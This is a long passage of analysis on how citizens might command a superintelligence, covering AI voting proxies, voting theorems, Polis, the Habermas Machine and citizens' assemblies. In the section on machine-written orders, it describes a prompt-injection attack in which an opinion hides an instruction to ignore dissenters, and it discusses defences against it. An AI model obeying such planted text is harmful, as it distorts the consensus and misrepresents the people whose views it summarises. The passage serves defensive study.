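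Large errors can remain even when accuracy is higher. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two models six facts about each of several thousand American voters and asked which presidential candidate each voter had chosen. For the 2020 election, both models were right about 85 percent of the time. This was easier than predicting a vote on a reservoir, because there were only two candidates and the models knew each voter's ideology.

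Across three elections, one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, underestimated the Democratic share of men's votes by 8.5 to 10.6 points and overestimated women's by 3.3 to 8.6 points, which made the gap between men and women about three times as wide as the real one. In 2020 both models overestimated the Democratic share among Native Americans by more than 13 points, although the survey included only 89 of them.

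AI proxies can exaggerate a group's opinion if each one casts the vote its citizen is more likely to cast. Suppose 60 percent of nurses support a proposal and a model has no other information about them. It will rate each nurse as 60 percent likely to vote yes, so every nurse's proxy will vote yes. Each proxy could instead cast 0.6 of a vote for the proposal and 0.4 against it, which would give the right total. In the study by Qi and colleagues, however, splitting votes by averaging a model's repeated answers changed the groups' results by no more than 1.5 points, because the models usually gave the same answer every time.

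Telling Claude not to under-represent a voter's racial or ethnic community roughly doubled its worst racial error in two of the three elections. Withholding a voter's gender or education made Claude fairer, but withholding race raised both models' average error across racial groups by over 40 percent. A country that wanted fair proxies would therefore have to test which facts about voters to give them, and the right facts might differ for each model.

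### How unequal errors can reverse a vote

Suppose 52 percent of citizens support an order and 48 percent oppose it. If proxies are right for a share a of the supporters and a share b of the opponents, the yes vote will be

0.52 × a + 0.48 × (1 − b)

If the proxies are right 62 percent of the time for both supporters and opponents, an order that 52 percent of citizens support gets 32.2 + 18.2, or about 50.5 percent of the proxy vote. The order still passes, but its lead shrinks from 4 points to about 1. In an electorate of millions, that lead is safe as long as the proxies make independent mistakes. But a random panel of 1,001 people would give the wrong result about 10 percent of the time if its members voted themselves, and about 38 percent of the time if these proxies voted for them.

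Now suppose the proxies are right for 60 percent of supporters and 70 percent of opponents. Supporters' proxies contribute 31.2 points to the yes vote and opponents' proxies contribute 14.4, for a total of 45.6 percent, so the order fails. These proxies are right for 64.8 percent of citizens overall, which makes them more accurate than the earlier proxies, which got the result right.

The gap between the two sides can be much smaller than 10 points and still reverse the vote:

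| Proxies are right for this share of supporters | The order fails if they are right for more than this share of opponents |
|---|---|
| 60% | 60.8% |
| 62% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 77.1% |
| 85% | 87.9% |
| 95% | 98.8% |

The order is certain to pass only when proxies are right for more than about 96.2 percent of supporters. None of the models in these studies came close to that. Developers should publish accuracy for each side and each large group, because average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a close vote will produce the right result.

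### When every proxy runs on the same model

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their owners. By the time of the study, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. An agent could write an opinion from its general notes on its owner, or interview the owner about the topic first.

The researchers scored how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. Opinions written from general notes were more alike (0.745) than those written after an interview (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from notes began with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. When agents have little information about their owners' views on a topic, the model's own habits seem to shape the opinions instead. The comparison is tentative, since only 33 opinions came from interviews.

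Gudiño-Rosero argues that competition between AI suppliers makes manipulation less likely because people can switch. Competition may do less to prevent unintentional errors. Agents that people ran outside the website probably used a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as alike (0.747). In Brazil, taking the majority answer of several models worked no better than using a single model. In the American study, both models underestimated the Democratic share of men's votes in every election.

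Fairness also creates pressure to use a single model. Free Systems cites research on negotiations in which people with smaller models got worse deals and often failed to notice. If proxies bargain over laws, citizens with better proxies will have more power than others, even though each citizen has one vote. Giving everyone the same proxy would solve that problem, but all the proxies would then have the same blind spots.

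The problem is worst if the shared model is the superintelligence that the public commands. It would then predict the orders it has to follow, so citizens would be nominally in command while the system mostly followed its own predictions of what they want. An obedient system would predict honestly, but it could still be wrong about what people value. The same mistake could then affect the vote, the way the system carried out the order, and its report on whether people were satisfied.

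An independently built model could run the proxies instead, though it might share some mistakes. A better check would be to have 10,000 randomly chosen citizens vote for themselves on each important question, which would measure public support to within about one percentage point. If the proxy result was 45.6 percent when the true figure was 52, the error would be obvious.

But if 10,000 people can answer the question that accurately, the other 40 million proxies add little. The Brazilian study suggests that predictions help most when few people have stated their choices. Using choices from 5 percent of participants, about 13 people, Gudiño-Rosero could explain about 30 percent of the variation in the policies' popularity. Adding a model's predictions for other participants raised this to about 75 percent. With choices from a quarter of participants, adding predictions raised the figure by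 only 7 to 10 percentage points. Proxies may therefore be most useful for the many small questions that would otherwise get no human attention.

### Whether a prediction is a mandate

Even if a proxy could predict a citizen's vote almost perfectly, the prediction wouldn't count as the citizen's consent. A shop that correctly predicts that a customer will buy a pair of shoes still can't charge the customer's card before the customer agrees. Low and Duys accept a similar point about proxies, that learning what people would prefer doesn't give anyone a mandate to act for them.

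Citizens could give an AI proxy a mandate by appointing it. Clients are bound by what their lawyers agree to because they hired those lawyers, even if the lawyers sometimes misjudge what they want. By this reasoning, a citizen who knowingly appoints a proxy that is right about what they want 62 percent of the time has authorised its votes, but even 99 percent accuracy would not give a proxy authority to vote for someone who never appointed it.

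Few citizens may bother to appoint an AI proxy. Fulay and colleagues report that when the investment company Vanguard let small investors choose a policy for voting their shares, only 2 percent of those eligible took part. Public support for AI in government can also be shallow. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, but Gudiño-Rosero notes that a candidate offering to be an "AI mayor" in the Japanese city of Tama got 4,013 votes in 2018 and only 516 in 2022.

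A government could enrol everyone automatically and announce full turnout, but most of the votes would come from proxies that nobody had chosen. Counting people who haven't appointed a proxy as not voting would be more honest, even though those who do appoint one might not be typical of the country.

Appointing a proxy also requires deciding whether it should use its own judgment or follow the citizen's wishes. Free Systems cites the politician Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgment and betrays them if he gives it up for their opinion. Political theorists call such a representative a trustee, and one who follows voters' wishes a delegate. Alexander's proxies would be closer to trustees, since they would vote as wiser versions of their owners would.

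Owners can test a proxy that copies their views by voting on a few questions themselves and comparing the answers. This doesn't work for a proxy that acts as a trustee, because it can explain any disagreement by saying that the owners would agree if they knew more. A country could brief a random group of owners thoroughly and see whether they come to agree with their proxies, but the briefing might steer them. Burke's voters could replace him without settling what wiser voters would think.

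The two roles are hard to tell apart when people have no opinion yet. One Stanford student's proxy told him that he wanted companies to be transparent but not restricted. He had never said this, but he thought it was exactly right. The proxy may have found a principle behind his answers or suggested one that he liked. Free Systems admits that the class sometimes seemed to be letting the AI think for them.

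### Lechterman's critique and the loss of practice

Lechterman thinks Hidalgo's plan misunderstands what politicians do. Besides passing on what voters want, they find experts, negotiate and exercise moral judgment. He doubts that AI will match their persuasion and judgment in the foreseeable future. His doubt about persuasion already looks dated, since current models out-persuade champion debaters. A superintelligence might also have the judgment to give excellent advice, but voters would still need someone to hold responsible for following it.

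Lechterman's objection about deliberation is harder to answer with better technology. People often discover what they think, and which of their opinions are prejudices, when they have to defend their opinions to others. A proxy trained on opinions its owner has never had to defend will carry them into every vote. Exchanges with other proxies might change its position, but its owner would learn nothing from them. He also reports some philosophers' view that people would feel alienated even from good laws if those laws did not come from their own agency, though he is unsure how much this matters.

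AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) supports proxies but warns that people could lose the habit of democracy. Someone whose proxy tells them every day what they supposedly believe may start to believe it, and their later answers will then make the proxy look accurate. Citizens who command a superintelligence must still be able to judge an order, because they need the same skill to overrule their proxies.

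The usual reply is that citizens stay in charge because they can override a proxy before it votes and revise its model of their views afterwards. AI Frontiers suggests that a proxy should predict its user's answer to a new question and then check whether the prediction was right, so that both learn how often the proxy needs to consult the user.

This works only if owners pay attention. Suppose a proxy casts 1,000 votes a week and gets 150 wrong. An owner who spends an hour a week checking votes, at one minute each, will see 60 of them and find about nine mistakes. The owner would find more if the proxy could flag its doubtful votes, but asking a model the same question again may not reveal which ones those are. When asked five times, Claude gave the same answer every time for more than 99 percent of American voters, including most of those it got wrong.

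Habermolt tries to bring owners back with a weekly email about whichever of their proxy's actions seems most likely to misrepresent them. Low and Duys found that getting people to return was at least as hard as representing them or combining their views, though they had treated revision as an afterthought. They think people don't bother to check when a deliberation changes nothing. Votes that command a superintelligence would matter far more, but each person would still cast only one of millions, and many people skip ordinary referendums for that reason.

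Habermolt recalculates a group's statement as soon as a proxy's owner edits an opinion, but a correction comes too late if the superintelligence has already carried out an irreversible order. Proxies should therefore ask their owners before voting on important orders, and abstain if they get no answer.

If proxies also abstained on smaller questions whenever they were uncertain, as Habermolt's agents are meant to do, the people they had the least information about would lose the most votes. These would often be people who have little time to train a proxy, or whose opinions differ from what a model would predict.

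## Combining millions of opinions into one instruction

AI proxies, like voters in a referendum, answer questions that somebody else has written. Citizens could instead say what they want in their own words, and a machine could read everything and write the instruction. The instruction could then include options that nobody would have thought to put on a ballot. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, point to Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, in which the ballot offered voters no compromise.

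If 40 million adults each wrote 65 words, one person working full time would need about 87 years to read them all, so only a machine could do the reading.

A machine that writes the order sets the agenda as well as counting the votes. Two honest readers of the same opinions can write different orders, although they should get the same total if they count the same ballots. There is also no limit on how much one opinion can influence a summary, whereas a ballot adds only one vote to one side.

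### What two theorems rule out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings is free of defects. Suppose two or more voters each rank at least three options, in any order they like, and a rule turns every possible set of rankings into one consistent collective ranking. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if every voter ranks A above B, so does the collective ranking.
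- **Independence:** the collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B, and not on where anyone puts C.
- **No dictator:** there is no voter whose every strict preference the collective ranking must follow.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to any rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings without using chance, when at least three options can win. If no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, the rule always picks one particular voter's favourite among the options that can win.

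The malaria vote, in which 40 percent preferred gene drives, 35 percent vaccination and 25 percent bed nets, shows both problems. If only first choices count, gene drives win. Without bed nets on the ballot, gene drives would lose to vaccination, 60 to 40, so including the least popular option changes the winner. Supporters of bed nets could also stop gene drives from winning by falsely claiming to like vaccination best.

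A superintelligence can't avoid these limits by inventing a better rule, because the theorems cover every possible rule. Bachmann and colleagues propose treating a deployed AI system as a voting rule and judging it by the same kinds of conditions. Free-form opinions offer a way around Arrow's theorem, since people can express how strongly they feel as well as what they prefer. But if a machine gives more weight to strong feelings, people have a reason to exaggerate them. The philosopher Allan Gibbard also proved a version of the second theorem that covers anything a voter might submit, including an essay.

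Neither theorem shows that people will lie often or that the results will be bad. Voters usually need to know what others will answer before they can gain by lying. That is hard in an electorate of 40 million, though a superintelligence could forecast those answers for them. With only two options, majority rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions and nobody gains by lying.

Arrow's independence condition matters most here. If a rule violates it, adding a draft can change which of the others wins, and a machine can write any number of drafts.

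### Polis and Anthropic's public constitution

Polis, an open-source platform that Taiwan has used for national policy, leaves the writing to people. It works in four steps:

1. Participants write short statements about an issue.
2. They vote on one another's statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass".
3. The software groups people who voted alike.
4. It looks for statements that bridge the groups, meaning that people in every group tend to agree with them.

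To find these, Polis multiplies together the share of each group that agrees, after a small adjustment for groups that have cast few votes. Suppose it has found one group of 900 people and another of 100:

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everyone | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build on the farmland by the station | 95% | 10% | 86.5% | 0.10 |
| Build on old factory sites first | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
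| Housing matters to all of us | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0.96 |

The farmland proposal ranks above the factory sites proposal in a simple count but below it on the bridging score. The score gives the small group as much weight as the large one, which protects minorities but also lets an organised bloc defeat a popular statement by voting together. Because the score rewards agreement, an empty statement can also beat both real proposals, as the last row shows.

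In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the participants submitted 1,127 statements and voted on an average of about 34 each. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of the ideas in it matched those in the constitution Anthropic had already written for its own models.

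The exercise shows that a public can supply rules that a developer can use in training. But each person voted on only about 3 percent of the statements, so support for any one statement is estimated from a fraction of the participants. Staff also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for a model. If the document had been an order to a superintelligence, those staff would have had a lot of power over what it meant.

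### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that writes the statements itself. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. It usually works with five people at a time:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
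2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions. The rule stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
4. The group members rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system writes revised drafts, the members rank those, and they then choose between the old winner and the new one.

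The experiments involved 5,734 adults in Britain. To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. Mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members preferred the system's statement 56 percent of the time and the mediator's 44 percent. These mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system is better than an experienced negotiator. The system's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

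In three further samples, members preferred the statement revised after criticism to the first version 64 to 68 percent of the time. Revision also gave minority opinions more weight. On average, the minority made up 29 percent of a divided group, and the weight of its opinions rose from 29 percent in the first statement to 36 percent in the revised one.

People's views also moved closer together. In one sample, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions didn't converge. In an online assembly of 200 people who mirrored the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements caused such shifts. Even so, the process can change people's views as well as record them, enough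 to turn a minority into a majority.

Tessler and colleagues tested groups of no more than five. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests including more people by working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each group would agree on a statement. The system would combine these statements ten at a time until one was left. Residents could inspect the statements at every layer.

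Layers can distort the result, though. Suppose each table adopted whatever six of its ten members wanted, and each later layer did the same. A bloc of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people could then control the statement of all 1,000, if they sat at the right tables. With 100 million people and eight layers, 1.7 percent of them would be enough. Assigning seats by lot would defeat such a bloc, but a view held by one person in ten would then be outnumbered at almost every table and might disappear in the first layer. The Habermas Machine should do better because it gives minorities some weight, but even a small loss at each of eight layers could add up to a serious one.

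### Several statements instead of one

When people disagree deeply, a single statement may hide what they think. Fish and colleagues instead produce a slate, a short list in which each statement represents an equal share of the people. With 100 people and five statements, the process is:

1. A model looks for the statement with the highest possible 20th-best rating, so that at least 20 people like it as much as possible.
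2. The process adds it to the slate and sets aside the 20 people who would rate it highest.
3. It repeats this with the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on.

The process is designed to guarantee "balanced justified representation". A slate of k statements meets this standard if there is at least one acceptable way to match n people to the statements in equal numbers. A matching is unacceptable if, for some rating level, a group of at least n/k people would all rate another possible statement at or above that level but all rate their own matched statements below it.

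Fish and colleagues prove that their slate always passes if the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. They also show that, unless people's preferences are endlessly complicated, the model can write the statements from a random sample whose size doesn't grow with the population. That would make the method usable for a whole country.

Real models make mistakes, and GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as errors grow. It still protects a neglected group, but the group must be larger or the statement it is missing must be a bigger improvement. Their version also limits the slate's total length and divides the space in proportion to support. If nine in ten people hold one view, giving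 both sides equal length would mislead readers.

In a trial, 100 Americans described their views on abortion, the process turned these into five statements, and another 100 Americans rated them. The researchers then matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the second 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o wrote five statements in response to a single request, the figure was 78, so most of the success seems to come from the model and not from the theorem. The theorem may help more with people who are left out. The researchers looked for groups who would all have been better served by a statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five people under the process's slate and nine under GPT-4o's, both well short of the 20 needed to violate the guarantee.

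However, no system could obey all five statements in the slate. Three clearly supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but accepted it in cases of hardship. Slates would be more useful for deciding which options should be on a ballot than as orders.

### Acting on what people would want

Polis, the Habermas Machine and slates all start from opinions people have expressed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He hoped this would prevent the programmers of the first superintelligence from imposing their own values on everyone else. In outline, the system would:

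1. build a model of each person's mind;
2. work out how that person's wishes would develop with more knowledge, more reflection and more time among other people who were also developing;
3. act where the resulting wishes agree, and hold back where they conflict or where it can't predict them.

In a simple example from Yudkowsky, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B serves him better, and he would agree as soon as he looked inside. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The distance is tiny in this example, but it might be enormous if the system concluded that, after a thousand years of reflection, humanity would want to give up cities.

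The proposal is appealing because people's present wishes can be ignorant or cruel. Many of the Swiss men who voted against women's suffrage in 1959 might have voted for it if they had understood more, and a good extrapolation of their wishes could have given Swiss women the vote twelve years earlier.

But under popular command, citizens' decisions are the orders, and an extrapolated wish is not a decision anybody has made. Citizens could vote to adopt the method, and that vote would be a real order. Afterwards, they could not tell a faithful extrapolation from a mistaken one, because either could produce acts that surprise them and only wiser versions of themselves could confirm which it was.

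Citizens could test short extrapolations by having the system seal a prediction of how 500 randomly chosen people would vote after studying a question for a month, then comparing it with the actual votes. A correct prediction would be some evidence that the method works over a month, but very little evidence that it works over a thousand years of moral change.

Coherent extrapolated volition remains popular command only while citizens can reject its results. Without that veto, people would be ruled by a machine's theory of what they would want. But if citizens had to approve each result, it would only provide advice, and they would probably reject the wise but strange conclusions that are the main reason for using it.

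### Team Mirai

Japan's Team Mirai, a political party founded in 2025 by the engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno, keeps much closer to what citizens say. Existential Hope's *Supercooperation* (2026), a report on a workshop in Seoul, describes the party's process. A citizen tells a chatbot about a problem, and the chatbot asks follow-up questions and drafts a proposal. The party receives the summary only if the citizen confirms it is accurate. If enough other people support the idea, it becomes an official proposal, which the party's lawmakers may introduce as a bill.

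The party won one seat in Japan's upper house in July 2025, and eleven in the lower house in February 2026 with almost 7 percent of the vote. Many of its bills are small and uncontroversial, such as extending the HPV vaccine to men. It takes no position on divisive issues, puts them to a direct vote and doesn't act without a consensus.

Team Mirai shows that ideas from chatbot conversations can reach a legislature, but its lawmakers and the rest of parliament can still stop a bad proposal. An obedient superintelligence would carry out its instructions without a parliament to check them, unless voters created one. Voters also couldn't avoid every divisive question, because doing nothing about housing or abortion is a decision that some people will oppose.

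### How machine-written orders go wrong

People who build these tools doubt that the tools are ready. Participants at the Seoul workshop used Polis to poll themselves, and the statement with the widest agreement was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail under real political incentives.

Even if no one tries to sabotage it, a system that looks for the text with the fewest objections may choose one with almost no content. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that this could happen if the Habermas Machine sought the approval of very large groups, although its statements for small groups were informative. In early tests by Fish and colleagues, a model sometimes wrote that abortion is "a sensitive and controversial topic" instead of taking a position. They added a filter for such statements, and it found none in the final trial.

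A bland instruction would transfer power to the superintelligence, which would have to decide whatever the wording left open. For example, "Build homes in a way that respects every community" might win 95 percent of the vote and leave the system to choose every site.

Summaries can also lose minority views. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 are about its effects on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might put these under "community impact" or leave them out. The position paper *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites research showing that language models often underrepresent minority views when they summarise. The Habermas Machine did the opposite, perhaps because participants in the minority could read the draft and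 object, which people whose opinions go into an ordinary summary often cannot do.

Other failures are deliberate. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction to the model inside what looks like an ordinary opinion, such as a command to ignore everyone who disagrees. Gudiño-Rosero tested such attacks on machine-written consensus statements, using data from a 2023 deliberation in Britain, and examined how their success varied with the balance of opinion and the attacker's rhetoric. Planted text could shift the consensus, but less so with defences such as software that detects injections, a structured record of each opinion in place of the raw text, and further training of the model.

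Even a weak attack could reverse the result on a closely divided question. Structured records seem the most promising defence for a whole electorate. If a model converts each opinion into a standard record separately, before any are combined, an instruction planted in one opinion should corrupt only that opinion's record, much as a forged ballot adds only one vote. However, a standard record loses some of the detail that made free-form opinions attractive.

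### Checking the text before anyone obeys it

Rival AI summarisers could each write an order from the same opinions and criticise the others' drafts. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* cites an experiment in which AI-written criticisms helped people find more flaws in summaries. Rivals are most useful when they disagree, because people can then see where to check for flaws. Agreement is less informative, because models from different developers can share a bias or be misled by the same planted text.

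Traceable quotations would link each clause of the order to the opinions behind it. Weinberg also wants participants to see how the system classified their contributions, so that they can report mistakes. Quotations make it easy to catch a consensus that the machine invented, but they don't reveal opinions that it left out. People could check for omissions by reading a random sample of the comments. In the transport example, a sample of 200 would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one comment about the neighbourhood, and a few volunteers could read that many in a day.

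Fish and colleagues suggest leaving the final decision to participants, who would vote on the machine's slate alongside statements that other participants wrote. The slate would pass only if none of those statements revealed a group large enough to deserve representation that hadn't received it. This check works even if the model is biased or somebody has tampered with it, as long as someone in the neglected group has written down what the group wants.

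For a single order, the simplest check is a yes-or-no vote, in which nobody gains by lying. But if the machine drafts the order, it has the power of an agenda-setter making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and it could win with a text far from what most voters want. Adding a rival text, preferably one that people wrote without the machine, would limit that power. The ballot would then have three options, counting the status quo, so the two theorems would apply again, but some tactical voting seems acceptable in exchange for a real alternative.

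Even with a rival text on the ballot, the machine's draft could influence the people judging it. *Toward building deliberative digital media* warns that showing participants a consensus written by AI may be "leading the witness". Enríquez and colleagues would keep language models out of formal decisions and use them only to help people discuss and understand an issue. A final vote partly meets their concern because people make the formal decision, but a machine still chooses the text they vote on.

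A vote also can't settle what an unclear text means, since people may approve the same words for different reasons. Before the vote, the superintelligence should therefore publish the main actions it would take under each text, including where it would build and what it would give up, and the order should include those commitments.

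## Randomly selected assemblies with direct authority

Before approving a machine-written order, voters would have to read it, compare it with the alternatives and work out its effects, and most don't have the time. A citizens' assembly gives this work to a small group drawn by lot, who can spend days or months on it. If the assembly had direct authority, the superintelligence would carry out its decision without asking anyone else.

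### How the lottery works

Organisers start by inviting thousands of people at random. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that typically only 2 to 5 percent accept. Some groups, such as graduates, are overrepresented among the volunteers, so organisers set quotas, for example between 19 and 21 women in an assembly of 40, and a program draws an assembly that meets all of them.

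Quotas make volunteers' chances of selection unequal. Suppose graduates make up 40 percent of the public but 700 of the 1,000 volunteers for a 100-seat assembly. Quotas that match the public give graduates 40 seats and everyone else 60. A graduate who volunteers has a 5.7 percent chance of a seat, and a volunteer without a degree has a 20 percent chance.

With one quota, this is easy to work out. With six or seven that overlap, it is hard to find any assembly that satisfies them all. Older software filled the seats one at a time, avoiding people who seemed likely to cause a problem later, and this left some volunteers with almost no chance. The algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues designed, LEXIMIN, works differently:

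1. It finds some assemblies that meet every quota.
2. It works out the fairest lottery among them, which is the one that makes the smallest individual chance as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.
3. It adds another assembly that would make the lottery fairer, and repeats this until no addition helps.
4. It draws one assembly from the final lottery.

In one real case, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4 percent. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.03 percent chance with the older software and a 2.6 percent chance with LEXIMIN. Volunteers can also check the draw. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers published 1,000 numbered possible assemblies, so each volunteer could see how many included them, and then picked one with lottery machines.

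*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that volunteers can guarantee themselves a seat under LEXIMIN by lying about their characteristics, a weakness that matters more when seats carry power. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, offer an alternative that gives every assembly that meets the quotas the same chance of selection. It worked on 78 of 86 real lotteries. The result is as unpredictable as the quotas allow, which makes it harder to bribe the winners in advance, but individual chances are less equal than with LEXIMIN.

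### How closely an assembly matches the public

Even a perfect lottery sometimes draws an unusual group. The table assumes that everyone in the country is equally likely to be a member, and counts a tie as falling short of a majority.

| Members | A view held by 60% of the public lacks a majority | A view held by 52% lacks a majority | A 3% minority has no member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% of the time | about 38% | about 5% |
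| 300 | under 0.1% | about 26% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | about 11% | under 0.1% |

An assembly of 100 is therefore fairly reliable when the public leans clearly one way, and not much better than a coin toss when it is closely divided. People could exploit this by resubmitting a rejected order. If 48 percent of the public support an order, an assembly of 100 has about a 31 percent chance of approving it, but the chance that at least one of three new assemblies approves it is about 67 percent. A rejected order should not go to a new assembly until some minimum period has passed.

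Low response rates could distort an assembly more than chance in the draw. Suppose 48 percent of the public support an order, and supporters accept an invitation 4 percent of the time while opponents accept 3 percent of the time. Supporters would then be 55 percent of the volunteers, and an assembly of 100 drawn at random from them would approve the order about 83 percent of the time. An assembly of 1,000 would almost always approve it, because a larger sample matches the volunteers more closely. Quotas for age or education would not fix this unless those traits correlated with opinion on the order. Compulsory service, as on a jury, would remove most of the bias but fill some seats with people who resent being there.

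### Ireland and France

Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 had 66 citizens drawn by lot, 33 politicians and a chair. It recommended 18 constitutional amendments, and the public voted on two of them in May 2015. Voters approved same-sex marriage with 62 percent of the vote, as Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026) records, and heavily rejected a lower minimum age for presidents. A later assembly, with 99 citizens and no politicians, recommended allowing abortion, and voters agreed in 2018 by about two to one.

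The next attempt, which followed an assembly on gender equality, failed when the government put two amendments to voters in March 2024. Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality* reports that 67.7 percent of voters rejected a wider definition of the family and 73.9 percent rejected new wording on care. The government had replaced the assembly's own proposal on care. I-CONnect's *The future for citizens’ assemblies in Ireland* points out that the wording on the ballot was weaker, apparently so that nobody could enforce it against the state. Some commentators still blamed the assembly model for the defeat. The earlier successes are also hard to interpret, since Irish opinion on marriage and abortion was already changing and nobody knows how the votes would have gone without the assemblies.

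France convened 150 people for seven sessions from October 2019 to June 2020 to find ways of cutting the country's emissions by 40 percent by 2030. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) calls the convention a "cautionary tale of the state making a promise it cannot keep". The members made 149 proposals. According to the French site Natura Sciences, President Macron rejected three and promised to pass on the other 146 without a filter ("sans filtre").

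*What went wrong with the French climate convention* reported a 2021 count in which the government had accepted 10 percent of the proposals unchanged and 37 percent in modified form, and had rejected 53 percent. By 2025, the government had implemented 20 percent as written and another 51 percent in modified form, according to *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025). The paper also found that the government had favoured incentives over regulation, and detailed proposals over vague ones.

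Both countries' assemblies only gave advice. According to its website, the Citizens' Assembly makes recommendations that do not bind anyone, although the Irish government and parliament promise to respond in detail. It therefore sits at L1 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues, as does nearly every modern assembly. Brussels, Paris and the German-speaking region of Belgium have made assemblies permanent, but elected politicians still make the final decisions. Athenian juries, which could cancel a decree, had far more power.

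Few people have a reason to bribe or threaten an assembly whose advice a government can ignore, so a clean record so far is weak evidence that an assembly commanding a superintelligence would resist bribes and threats. Governments have also screened assemblies' proposals before acting on them. An obedient superintelligence would have carried out all 149 French proposals, including the badly drafted ones and those that Macron's ministers quietly weakened.

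### How much deliberation changes people

The best evidence on how deliberation affects opinions comes from deliberative polls, which survey a random sample before and after it discusses an issue. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals. They read balanced briefings, talked in groups of about 13, questioned opposing experts and then gave their opinions confidentially. Another 844 people answered the same surveys without taking part.

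Before the weekend, 65 percent of the Republicans wanted to admit fewer refugees, and afterwards 34 percent did. Republican support for protecting immigrants who had arrived as children rose from 36 to 61 percent. Democrats became less supportive of some of their party's more ambitious economic proposals. The two sides moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided the parties most, while the views of people who had stayed at home hardly changed.

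Most of the change in participants' opinions faded. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) placed people on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then rose to 4.01 ten months later. Compared with the control group, the lasting effect on policy opinions seems to have been about zero, although participants voted differently a year later.

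Fishkin and his colleagues don't think the reversal matters for consultation, because the aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. It matters more if the assembly gives orders, because a superintelligence could spend years carrying out an order that the assembly's members had stopped believing in within the first year.

### Frazier's constitution council

Groups of citizens already give their views on AI in several American projects, including a civic assembly in Snohomish County and panels in Utah. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists these projects and suggests that a standing council could turn such input into oversight. The idea for the council comes from *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), which proposes that 100 randomly selected people decide which values AI models should have.

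Members would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would then choose three constitutions, like the one Anthropic has for Claude, from those submitted to them. AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures could submit one. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three, and Frazier expects that few would give up the contracts instead. The choices would last two years, and the next council could keep, amend or replace them.

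This is more power than any assembly on AI has had, but it only allows the assembly to set limits, not to give orders. Companies would also pick whichever of the three constitutions suited them best, so the least demanding one might become the standard in practice.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would have a large influence over the council. It would screen the submissions, probably compile much of the briefing with help from industry experts, and decide when a change in AI capabilities called for an early review. Although Frazier stresses that the center would not choose the constitutions, it would provide most of what the members knew when they chose.

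### An assembly that gives orders

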